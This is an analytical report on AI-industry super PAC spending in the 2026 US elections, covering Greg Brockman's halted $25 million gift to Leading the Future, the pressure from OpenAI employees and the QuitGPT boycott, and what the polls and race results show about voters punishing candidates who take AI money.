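Refusing direct contributions also makes fundraising harder, mostly because it takes more time. One Democrat told NOTUS of spending about 40 hours a week on fundraising, because a newcomer doesn't know many donors. Jayapal, who has long refused corporate PAC money, said she spent about two hours a month on fundraising calls and raised most of her money through texts and emails. Well-known progressives can therefore refuse with little difficulty, but a first-time candidate in a competitive district may find it much harder. Casar told NOTUS that there was "still a structural problem", which is why his caucus wants a law to limit contributions to super PACs.

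### American Priorities and the charge of hypocrisy

Some candidates who denounced super PACs also benefited from them. The pro-Palestinian super PAC American Priorities had helped Allam and planned to spend $2 million supporting Adam Hamawy, a surgeon who had worked in a Gaza hospital and was running for Congress in New Jersey. Goldman made this complaint about Lander, who was backed by the Working Families Party, which has its own super PAC.

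Allam's defence that she couldn't control such spending applies equally to Foushee, so it gives voters no reason to blame only one of them. It also doesn't explain why a candidate who condemns one super PAC's advertisements says nothing about another's.

A better defence is that American Priorities has different aims from Jobs and Democracy. The voters who wrote to Allam and Foushee asked them to refuse support from large technology companies, and American Priorities is not a technology company. Allam could accept its help without breaking her promise, just as Casar can reject LTF without objecting to every super PAC. That defence works only for candidates who limit their criticism to particular donors, not for those who tell voters that all super PACs corrupt elections.

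Supporters of American Priorities can also argue that it merely evens out a contest that AIPAC started. Cohen rejects this argument, calling progressive super PACs "one step forward, three steps back" because they legitimize a system in which large donors drown out small ones. His objection is strongest when both sides have rich supporters, since each can then use the other's spending to justify its own.

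Lander had the most complete answer to the charge. If Goldman had signed the People's Pledge, Lander would have owed $500,000 or $750,000 for every $1 million the Working Families Party's super PAC spent on his behalf.

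## Why OpenAI's president stopped giving to Leading the Future

A donor can stop paying for a super PAC's advertisements, whereas a candidate can only disown them. Casar claimed on 30 September 2026 that the pressure on LTF was working. His only example was a donor, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had told his staff more than three months earlier that he had no plans to give more.

### From the promise to the June message

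Brockman and his wife Anna promised LTF $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the couple had no history of political donations close to that size. They paid the first half, $12.5 million each. In February LTF told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that it still had not arrived by the end of June.

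OpenAI itself gave nothing. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, explained why in a memo to staff in February, the week Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action. Lehane said OpenAI would not fund political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*.

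After the memo, employees still pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with LTF at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI responded publicly on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that the Brockmans supported LTF in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It also told groups campaigning on AI not to use astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

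OpenAI left out Lehane's role in setting up LTF. Transformer reported that he had advised on its creation and that people in AI policy believed he had picked Josh Vlasto to help lead it. Neither organisation denied this. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI, had told Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". LTF and OpenAI both denied that the company had given any money. Leamer may have been counting money from Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the company's.

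About ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" that LTF "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Yildirim also quotes him as saying he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time", which leaves room for a later gift. In the lines reporters have quoted, he did not mention Democrats or the campaign against AI money, or say that he had changed his mind about regulation.

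Brockman never announced the decision publicly. The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September. Two days later, Semafor published *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an account of other leaked Slack messages. It starts on 1 June, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of the company's statement. The argument inside OpenAI was already under way by early June, months before the leaks were published.

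Lovely's title credits the employees. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) summarised the leak and wrote in its headline that OpenAI's president had given in to staff for fear of losing talent to Anthropic.

### What employees gave to the other side

OpenAI's employees could oppose Brockman's politics through donations without leaving the company. By mid-July, seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter rules for leading AI companies. Contributors who listed OpenAI as their employer had also given about $220,000 directly to three candidates: Alex Bores in New York, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) draws these figures from federal filings, Guardrails Alliance and reporting by WIRED and Transformer.

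One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, $200,000 to Dream NYC (a super PAC supporting Bores), and $28,000 to the three candidates. Including the Dream NYC gift, the employees gave about $635,000, two thirds of it from him. The Brockmans had given LTF nearly 40 times that amount. Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

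The smaller gifts are better evidence of how many people at OpenAI disagreed with Brockman. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, an August article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) counted 16 employees who had given Bores a total of $86,000 and 17 who had given Wiener $93,000. The two groups probably overlap, so this may be only 20 or so people in a large company. But several were safety researchers, whose opinion of OpenAI matters to its reputation. Anthropic's employees gave the same candidates more, at least $880,000 in direct donations by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. So someone who left OpenAI over LTF would have found a competitor whose staff and chief executive mostly shared their politics.

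Brockman cannot have been reacting to all of these donations. News of Guardrails Alliance's launch appeared about a week after his message, and WIRED did not report the employees' gifts to it until July. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) described the group as a $5 million super PAC, though it had received only about $742,000 by 30 June. Employees had started donating to candidates earlier. In early June, Transformer's tracker listed 18 contributions from OpenAI employees to Bores, worth $50,000, and 19 to Wiener, worth $53,050. Brockman was the only OpenAI employee it listed as a donor to LTF, which was then spending millions of dollars to defeat Bores.

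### The boycott of ChatGPT

QuitGPT, the boycott campaign that later organised the pledge against LTF, began over a different donation by Brockman. In early 2026, public records showed that he and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. That persuaded activists to start the boycott, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. On its website, QuitGPT said it wanted to make chief executives "think twice before they get in bed with Trump".

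Every figure for the boycott's size came from its organisers. They counted 17,000 pledges in the first weeks, and their count jumped when OpenAI agreed to let the American military use its models on classified networks. By 2 March they claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but this included people who had only shared a boycott message on social media, according to Farrant (2026) in Euronews. Soon afterwards they claimed 2.5 million, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. They later raised the figure to four million, based on website signatures, social media shares and reports of app use, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

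In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the group Psst.org, the boycott's organisers put the total at 4.5 million but estimated that only 200,000 subscriptions had been cancelled. Psst.org had not verified either figure. The cancellation estimate is the more useful one, but even if it is right, it doesn't show how many people left because of LTF, since the boycott grew fastest in response to the military contract.

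QuitGPT could still have affected Brockman without costing OpenAI much revenue. It tied customers' ChatGPT subscriptions to his personal donations, which is close to what he meant when he wrote that LTF kept reflecting on the company. The second payment was also due in the quarter when the boycott took off.

### Politicians, employees and the company's interests

If progressive politicians had caused Brockman's withdrawal, it should have come after they made association with LTF damaging, and he should have cared what they thought. Casar's August interview came too late to be the cause, as did a letter, dated by Yildirim to September, in which about 100 Democratic campaign staffers asked party leaders to reject LTF. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's appeal in March and the advocacy groups' letter in April came early enough, but both pressured candidates rather than donors. Brockman had also given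 $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., so he had presumably accepted that progressives would dislike him. Casar's explanation better fits Ron Conway, the Democratic donor who came to regret funding LTF.

Pressure from employees explains much more of Brockman's decision. He announced it only to staff, soon after they had confronted Lehane, and apologised for distracting them. If he had wanted to win over voters or Democrats, he would have had strong reason to announce it publicly in June. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a wider revolt led by elite researchers at the leading AI companies, so they were challenging their employers on more than LTF.

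The behaviour of LTF's other large donors supports the same explanation. Marc Andreessen, an ally of Trump, and Ben Horowitz had faced much of the same criticism from progressives, but it did not stop them from giving. Each had given LTF $12.5 million by the end of 2025 and $25 million by June, according to Transformer, so they doubled their gifts in the months when the Brockmans gave nothing. Unlike Brockman, they did not work alongside safety researchers who could leave for Anthropic. But their investment firm also opposed state AI laws that OpenAI had come to support, so they may simply have agreed with LTF more than he did.

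The second payment was already late at the end of March, before the May meeting with Lehane, which complicates the employee explanation. Staff may have complained privately before the meeting, and Lehane's February memo suggests that they were asking about political money. Brockman may also have delayed the payment for his own reasons and decided to stop giving only when the argument grew worse.

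OpenAI's president had some reasons of his own to stop giving. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, Stan reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Lehane told another outlet that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics". By mid-June, LTF had spent $7.6 million against Bores, and an Associated Press article in Fortune linked the company to the attack in its headline, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

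OpenAI had more to lose from such headlines than a year earlier. In early June it filed to sell shares to the public, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune carried on 13 June. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, told Fearn that top executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company". The share sale is therefore a plausible motive, but the only evidence for it is that Brockman wrote his message at about the same time.

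A disagreement over policy is less convincing as the main cause, because OpenAI and LTF's network were both moving away from LTF's original position. OpenAI had dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Within LTF's network, Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, and LTF itself endorsed New York's RAISE Act, the AI safety law that Bores had sponsored. When Brockman wrote about turning the ship, LTF's stated policies were already closer to OpenAI's than they had been when he made his first gift. He had also been withholding the money for months before OpenAI's clearest break on 9 September. That day, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted.

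Brockman gave the company's interests and the employees' complaints as reasons in the same sentence, and the two overlap. OpenAI depends on researchers its competitors would like to hire, so a donation that angered them was a business problem even if customers and investors never noticed it.

### Outside criticism that reached employees

Casar's claim could still be partly right if outside criticism persuaded people at OpenAI. Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside the company had led to Brockman's reversal, although as LTF's opponent it had an interest in saying so. Comments from two OpenAI employees provide some independent evidence. Jason Wolfe, a safety researcher who welcomed the June statement, said he disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF". His colleague Shantanu Jain was pleased that "we can now show congressional staff this blogpost", which suggests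 that LTF's reputation was making things difficult for OpenAI employees in Washington.

Most of what they had heard came from journalists and watchdog groups. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed anonymous accounts on X that posed as ordinary users. Only days after OpenAI had condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind the accounts. Lorenz had earlier uncovered a campaign linked to LTF that paid influencers to spread messages about China.

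The employees complained mostly about AI safety and honest advocacy, while progressives talked more about billionaires choosing Democratic nominees. Both groups wanted the same donor to stop giving, and progressive attacks probably added to the embarrassment, but the employees already had reasons to object to LTF that did not depend on Casar or his caucus. Casar's strongest claim to credit is that progressives helped make LTF notorious.

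### What LTF lost

LTF declined to comment on Brockman's decision. Earlier in June, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, had said that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, alone decided on candidates, policy and operations, so donors had no say.

The lost second payment of $25 million would have taken LTF's main super PAC past $100 million, the sum LTF announced at its launch. The PAC had received $75.8 million by 30 June, according to Fearn, all but about $800,000 of it from Andreessen, Horowitz and the two Brockmans. Andreessen and Horowitz's share had risen from about half at the end of 2025 to two thirds. LTF had presented itself as the voice of the whole AI industry, but without Brockman it depended almost entirely on the founders of one investment firm.

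LTF still had enough money for the elections after the loss. In late October its network reported $34 million in cash, more than four times the $7.4 million it had spent on general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised an analysis by Sledge. LTF was not spending the money it already had, though another $25 million would have given it a larger reserve for threatening politicians in later elections.

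## What polls and the 2026 elections show

In August 2026 Casar predicted that AI money would become as toxic as AIPAC's. On 8 October, less than four weeks before the midterms, a poll suggested that voters in key states already thought worse of AI campaign money than of AIPAC's. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), which reported the poll, quoted a warning that candidates should seek the AI industry's support "at their own peril".

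### What a poll about donors can predict

The ranking is probably more reliable than any estimate of how many votes a candidate would lose by taking either kind of money. People often overstate to pollsters how much a donor would affect their vote. If a pollster asks about two donors in the same way, respondents will exaggerate the effect of both, but the order can still be right. The order also depends on who answers. Democrats have turned against Israel much more than Republicans have, so AI money could hurt a candidate more than AIPAC's among all of a state's voters but less among Democrats. Progressives fought AIPAC mostly in Democratic primaries, so Democrats' answers matter more for Casar's comparison.

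Votes are harder to predict because a pollster tells every respondent who the donor is, and most voters never find out. A large effect in a poll can therefore become a small one in an election. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40% of voters say that AI money would make them less likely to support a candidate, but only a quarter of them hear about the money before election day. That leaves 10% of the electorate. If half of those voters already planned to vote for someone else, 5% remain. If one in five of them switches, the candidate loses 1% of the vote and the opponent gains it. That two-point change in the margin would still have defeated Foushee, who won her primary by one point.

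The earlier poll about AIPAC calls for the same caution. Nearly half of the Democrats polled said they could "never" support a candidate backed by AIPAC, but a month later two such candidates won Illinois primaries. Polls of this kind are more useful to campaigners deciding which donor to name in an attack, though they still have to pay to tell voters about that donor's backing.

Other polls covered the industry rather than its donations. In September Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants* (2026) reported that voters in swing districts were wary of AI companies and warm towards Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance. Those districts decide which party controls the House, so the finding mattered to Democrats who had no interest in Casar's wider programme. In April a Politico poll, which Currier quotes on an ethics blog, found that 44%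 of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, the most common answer. The polling firm, Public First, is separate from the super PAC network of the same name.

Opposition to data centres was stronger. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of respondents had fears about the growth of AI, and reports that seven in ten people oppose building data centres in their own communities. Congress was more divided. On Newsweek's five-point scale, where 5 is most favourable to the industry, Republican members averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97.

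An unpopular industry can still win elections with its money. In the same Politico poll, 45% of Americans said cryptocurrency was not worth the risk. Yet *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent in competitive primaries went to winners. Few voters dislike crypto enough to let it decide their choice of nominee, even when they know who paid for the advertisements. The polls do not show that AI was different in this respect.

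### Advertisements about AI

Campaign spending is better evidence than poll answers, because campaigns had something to lose. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which advertisements attacked technology companies or promised to hold them to account, at a cost of about $60 million. It said Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning large technology companies between 2020 and 2024. Campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it, and Tech Oversight concluded that more than 130 campaigns had separately found that this message worked.

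They were probably less separate than that. Democratic campaigns share consultants and polling, so a message that looks promising in one state soon spreads to others. Tech Oversight also had a cause to promote, since it wanted the party to turn away from "Silicon Valley fundraisers" after the election. Even so, such a large increase in two years shows that Democratic strategists expected voters to respond.

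Most of the advertisements were about subjects other than campaign money. The most common themes were data centres, the cost of living and corruption in Washington. One in Arizona linked the Republican congressman Eli Crane to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and to public money for data centres. Others called for a pause in building data centres or blamed AI for denied health insurance claims. An advertisement in North Carolina's 1st District came closer to Casar's argument by attacking the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support.

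Just before the election, Democrats bought another $4 million of advertisements to see whether anxiety about AI would hurt Republican incumbents in four competitive House districts. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) called this a test, but winning those districts would have been weak evidence that the issue hurt Republicans, because Democrats were gaining seats across the country, including where they said little about AI.

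### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman who once worked for the data analysis company Palantir, entered the race for New York's 12th District in October 2025, after Jerry Nadler decided to retire. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a law that requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents.

Sledge found that LTF and Public First spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, more than 40% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures of more than $8.1 million from LTF against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. An NPR report on WYSU's website (2026) put the total at more than $29 million by including other AI and technology groups.

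By Stan's figures, AI money favoured Bores by nearly two to one, and he lost. His loss could support the view that voters punish all AI money. If they punish only opponents of regulation, LTF's attacks should have helped him, but any help they gave was not enough for him to win.

Bores's supporters tried to use LTF's spending against it. This was Casar's message, with far more money behind it than in most races. Wimbish, in The American Prospect, reported that Guardrails Alliance made its first purchase of the election season in the district, spending $250,000 on two videos about how much AI billionaires wanted Bores to lose. Bores also sent LTF a legal demand to stop making what he called false statements about his work, according to Naked Capitalism (2026), a financial news blog.

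Bores's defeat is still a poor test of whether LTF's money is toxic, because voters who disliked LTF could oppose its agenda without voting for him. Micah Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety. LTF attacked Bores but had no candidate of its own for angry voters to reject. It also gained little on policy from the $8 million it spent, since Lasher supports AI regulation too.

LTF may have thought the warning to other politicians was worth the price. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune the message was that anyone who led a push for regulation without consulting the industry would become a target. He also argued that LTF would probably not exist if Anthropic had not worked to advance AI laws.

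Politicians could also have taken the opposite lesson from that week's primaries. Axios concluded that "challenging the industry isn't proving politically toxic". A Republican contest in Utah the same week suggested that attacking data centres did not guarantee success either. Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator, lost to Representative Blake Moore after trying to make a huge proposed data centre a central issue. Moore did not oppose the project, but he said local communities should have a say over its use of water and other resources.

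### Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois

The two Illinois races look like a better comparison, because LTF supported a Democrat in each and the primaries were on the same day. By mid-February it was backing both Bean and Jackson, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). It went on to spend about $1.1 million for Bean, who won in the 8th District, and $1.4 million for Jackson, who lost in the 2nd.

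Spending by AIPAC-linked groups explains the two results at least as well as voters' opinion of AI. In each race, those groups spent more than three times as much as LTF, and the better-funded side won. They supported Bean, who won in the 8th District, and Donna Miller, who beat Jackson in the 2nd.

Jackson had another serious weakness. He resigned from Congress in 2012 and went to prison for spending campaign money on himself, so his opponents could attack him over money without mentioning AI. Bean had also served in Congress, but had no similar scandal.

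Most of what Illinois voters heard about outside spending concerned AIPAC. Michigan Public's *Israel is a key issue in Democratic primaries* (2026) described that spending as a flashpoint. With so much argument about Israel, voters could easily have missed LTF's share of the advertising. Bean's victory shows that a Democrat could win with AI money, but it doesn't show that voters knew about the money and accepted it.

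### Other primaries

LTF did better among Republicans. Its candidates won all three Republican primaries it entered in Texas and North Carolina in March, and in Georgia it spent $1.1 million on two more winners, Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) also reported that LTF was spending $750,000 to support Republican congressman Andy Barr's Senate campaign, and Barr won his primary. The difference between the parties is consistent with AI money doing more harm among Democrats. But LTF had entered only a few Democratic primaries by then, and it chose its Republican candidates carefully. Gaines and Kingston were both running for safe seats, where the primary winner was very likely to win the general election.

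Ritchie Torres is the most useful Democratic example after Bean. AI Money Watch had publicised LTF's support for him, and he had not refused it. He won both his primary and the November general election. Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $2.8 million supporting him, almost all of it before the primary, according to White's *Election results*. But Torres was an incumbent in a safe district, and incumbents usually win, so AI money could have lowered his vote share by several points without putting his seat at risk.

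The results up to late May were discouraging for Casar's side. Axios found that AI and crypto groups had "largely succeeded in elevating their preferred candidates", while candidates who made outside money their main issue had mixed results. The Democrats who succeeded with that approach, such as Daniel Biss and Analilia Mejia, had focused on AIPAC. In March, Foushee also survived a direct attack on her AI support.

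White's tracker suggests the same over the whole year. Crypto and AI super PACs spent $133.8 million on primaries and runoffs for 88 seats, and 72% of it went to the winning side. They got the result they wanted in 80 seats, missed it in four and had mixed results in the other four. They did this well partly because they backed candidates who were already likely to win. But they could hardly have done so if AI or crypto money had been ruinous in primaries.

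### The retreat to safe seats

After New York, the AI super PACs became much more cautious. Sledge's calculation, published on 29 October, was that only 5% of their direct spending in the whole election cycle went to contested general election races. By then, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and LTF had spent another $7.4 million on the general election, so 5% would be roughly $3 million.

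According to Stan, LTF had spent about $10 million on the general election by election day, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. The remaining sum is well below the $34 million its network reported in October. The extra advertising explains only a small part of the difference, so the two figures may cover different committees. Either way, LTF kept at least twice as much as it spent on the general election.

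Several observers told Sledge that the PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He also mentioned people's fear that AI would take their jobs "and maybe kill us all". Sledge suggested that the New York primary might prove to be the race that made the industry step back.

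The contrast with Fairshake, the crypto super PAC whose method LTF had copied, supports this view. Fairshake spent heavily on contested Senate races in 2026, while LTF mostly stayed out of them despite having plenty of money. If both funds had simply wanted to build goodwill by supporting likely winners, their spending should have been more alike.

LTF also had a reason for caution unrelated to public opinion. If it had spent millions to keep Republicans in control of the Senate, it could have lost Democratic donors, as Fairshake had lost Ron Conway in 2024. In a safe seat, LTF could help a future member of Congress without offending the other party.

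A shortage of cash may explain Public First's cutback better than fear of voters does. Axios reported that its bipartisan super PAC had only about $494,000 at the end of June, and its Democratic one about $1.3 million, after spending heavily on Bores. The nonprofit behind them had far more money, but the law limits how much of it can go to elections. The two networks could easily have cut back at the same time for different reasons.

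### Results in competitive races

Molly White's figures at first seem to contradict Sledge's. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) wrote that nearly three quarters of the two industries' money went to competitive races, where most of it was spent on the losing side. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 of those races, and the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine. Super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

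Both findings can be right because they cover different groups. Sledge counted AI super PACs, while White added the much richer crypto ones. More than $64 million of the money spent on the losing side was crypto spending in the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won. Without Ohio, White's totals would show more money on the winning side than on the losing one. Her figures also include some primary spending on the same candidates, which Sledge counted separately.

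The table uses White's figures to separate the AI money from the crypto money in the called races. It leaves out Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin's 1st District, where she listed only crypto spending. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. You Can Push Back is a super PAC funded by a crypto billionaire, but it works mainly on AI regulation.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), including her primary runoff | Annie Andrews (D) won |
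| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) won |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) won |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) won |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |
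| North Carolina's 1st District | LTF, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Don Davis (D) won |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

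The AI spending in the table totals about $10 million, and roughly three quarters of it went to the losing side. White's broader conclusion therefore holds for AI money alone, though on a much smaller scale. South Carolina accounts for more than half of the losses.

The candidates' parties and the national swing to the Democrats explain almost all of these results. A Democrat won every race in the table except Nebraska, where the main challenger was an independent. Every losing candidate backed by AI money was a Republican. Public First wanted stronger regulation and LTF wanted to override state laws, but the Republicans that either group backed in these races all lost, except Ricketts.

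The way each side of the AI debate divided its spending between the parties also made the difference in their success look larger. Rouhandeh found that groups favourable to the industry spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. In a good year for Democrats, the sceptics were bound to look more successful even if no voter cared who paid for an advertisement. A good year for Republicans would probably have made LTF look much stronger.

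### Data centres in South Carolina

LTF's largest general election expenditure supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Earlier in the cycle, LTF had supported a different Graham, Senator Lindsey Graham. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to LTF spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a higher figure than White's. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

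Graham's defeat was remarkable because South Carolina usually elects Republicans to the Senate. But Andrews's nickname for him was about data centres, which voters could oppose without having heard of LTF. It would have worked just as well if Graham had supported data centres without taking any industry money. Democrats also unexpectedly won Senate seats that night in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent very little.

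Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reported. These votes are much clearer evidence of public feeling than any of the candidate races, because voters were not also judging a party, an unpopular president or a weak opponent. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. That anger made it dangerous to support the AI industry's building plans, but only indirectly made it dangerous to take the industry's money.

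A Democrat who accepted LTF's advertisements but opposed a local data centre might have lost fewer votes than one who refused the advertisements but supported the data centre. Casar had argued that politicians backed the industry because of its money, but voters did not need to accept that argument to vote against a data centre.

### How LTF judges its record

LTF measures success by whether it has helped people who will support its policy. In April it told Axios that it would expand to more races in the coming months and that it chose candidates for "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI" that would create jobs and protect users. By that standard, a member from a safe seat is as useful to LTF as one from a competitive seat, because each has one vote on whether to override state AI laws. LTF can count Torres's victory as a success even though he was never likely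 to lose.

Counting wins makes a super PAC that supports favourites look successful. Fairshake's spokesman said after the election that its network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White wrote that AI and crypto super PACs had both gone undefeated in races "they were always going to win". She found that Fairshake's network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates.

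LTF's win rate still matters to its influence because members of Congress know who advertised for them and may be grateful, even if they would have won anyway. But LTF had also hoped to frighten politicians, and safe victories do little to achieve that. Its best evidence that it can punish an opponent is still Bores's defeat, though the candidate who beat him also wants AI regulation.

Others connected with the industry were less satisfied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". As a rival of LTF, it had an interest in saying so. It had also backed losing candidates, spending nearly $1 million on Marques in Alabama and far more on Bores.

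### Whether any race shows a penalty

No race in 2026 isolates the effect of taking AI money. A good test would need two similar candidates from the same party with roughly equal help from other sources. Only one would have AI support, and voters would have to know about it. AI money went to both sides of Bores's race. Jackson had a criminal record and faced a better-funded opponent. Bean won, but most of her help came from AIPAC's allies. In November, the swing to the Democrats affected every race.

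Of the general election contests, Buckhout's race in North Carolina's 1st District came closest to testing whether AI super PAC support hurts a candidate. Her opponents named an AI super PAC's support as a reason to vote against her, and Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 to defeat her. She lost to Davis, but he was a Democratic incumbent in a good year for Democrats. Her final share of the vote cannot show how many people changed their minds because of the super PAC's support. To measure that, researchers would need to know how she polled before and after the attack, or how she did among voters who never saw it.

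The race in California's 34th District was a different kind of test because both candidates were Democrats: Jimmy Gomez and Angela Gonzales-Torres, who had attacked him over LTF's endorsement. It was still too close to call the morning after the November election. Even in same-party races like this one, challengers who attacked incumbents over AI money usually attacked them over several other things too.

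AI money may have lost candidates some votes, even though no race tested this cleanly. A penalty of one or two points would be hard to detect in most of these races but could change the result in a few. The primaries do rule out a very large penalty, since Bean and Torres won with publicly known AI support, and Foushee won after her opponent had made such support a central issue. LTF's caution in the autumn is the best sign that it feared a penalty. But LTF could see the same polls as everyone else, and its decision to stay away shows only how it expected voters to react, which is weaker evidence than a race in which voters punished a candidate for AI support.
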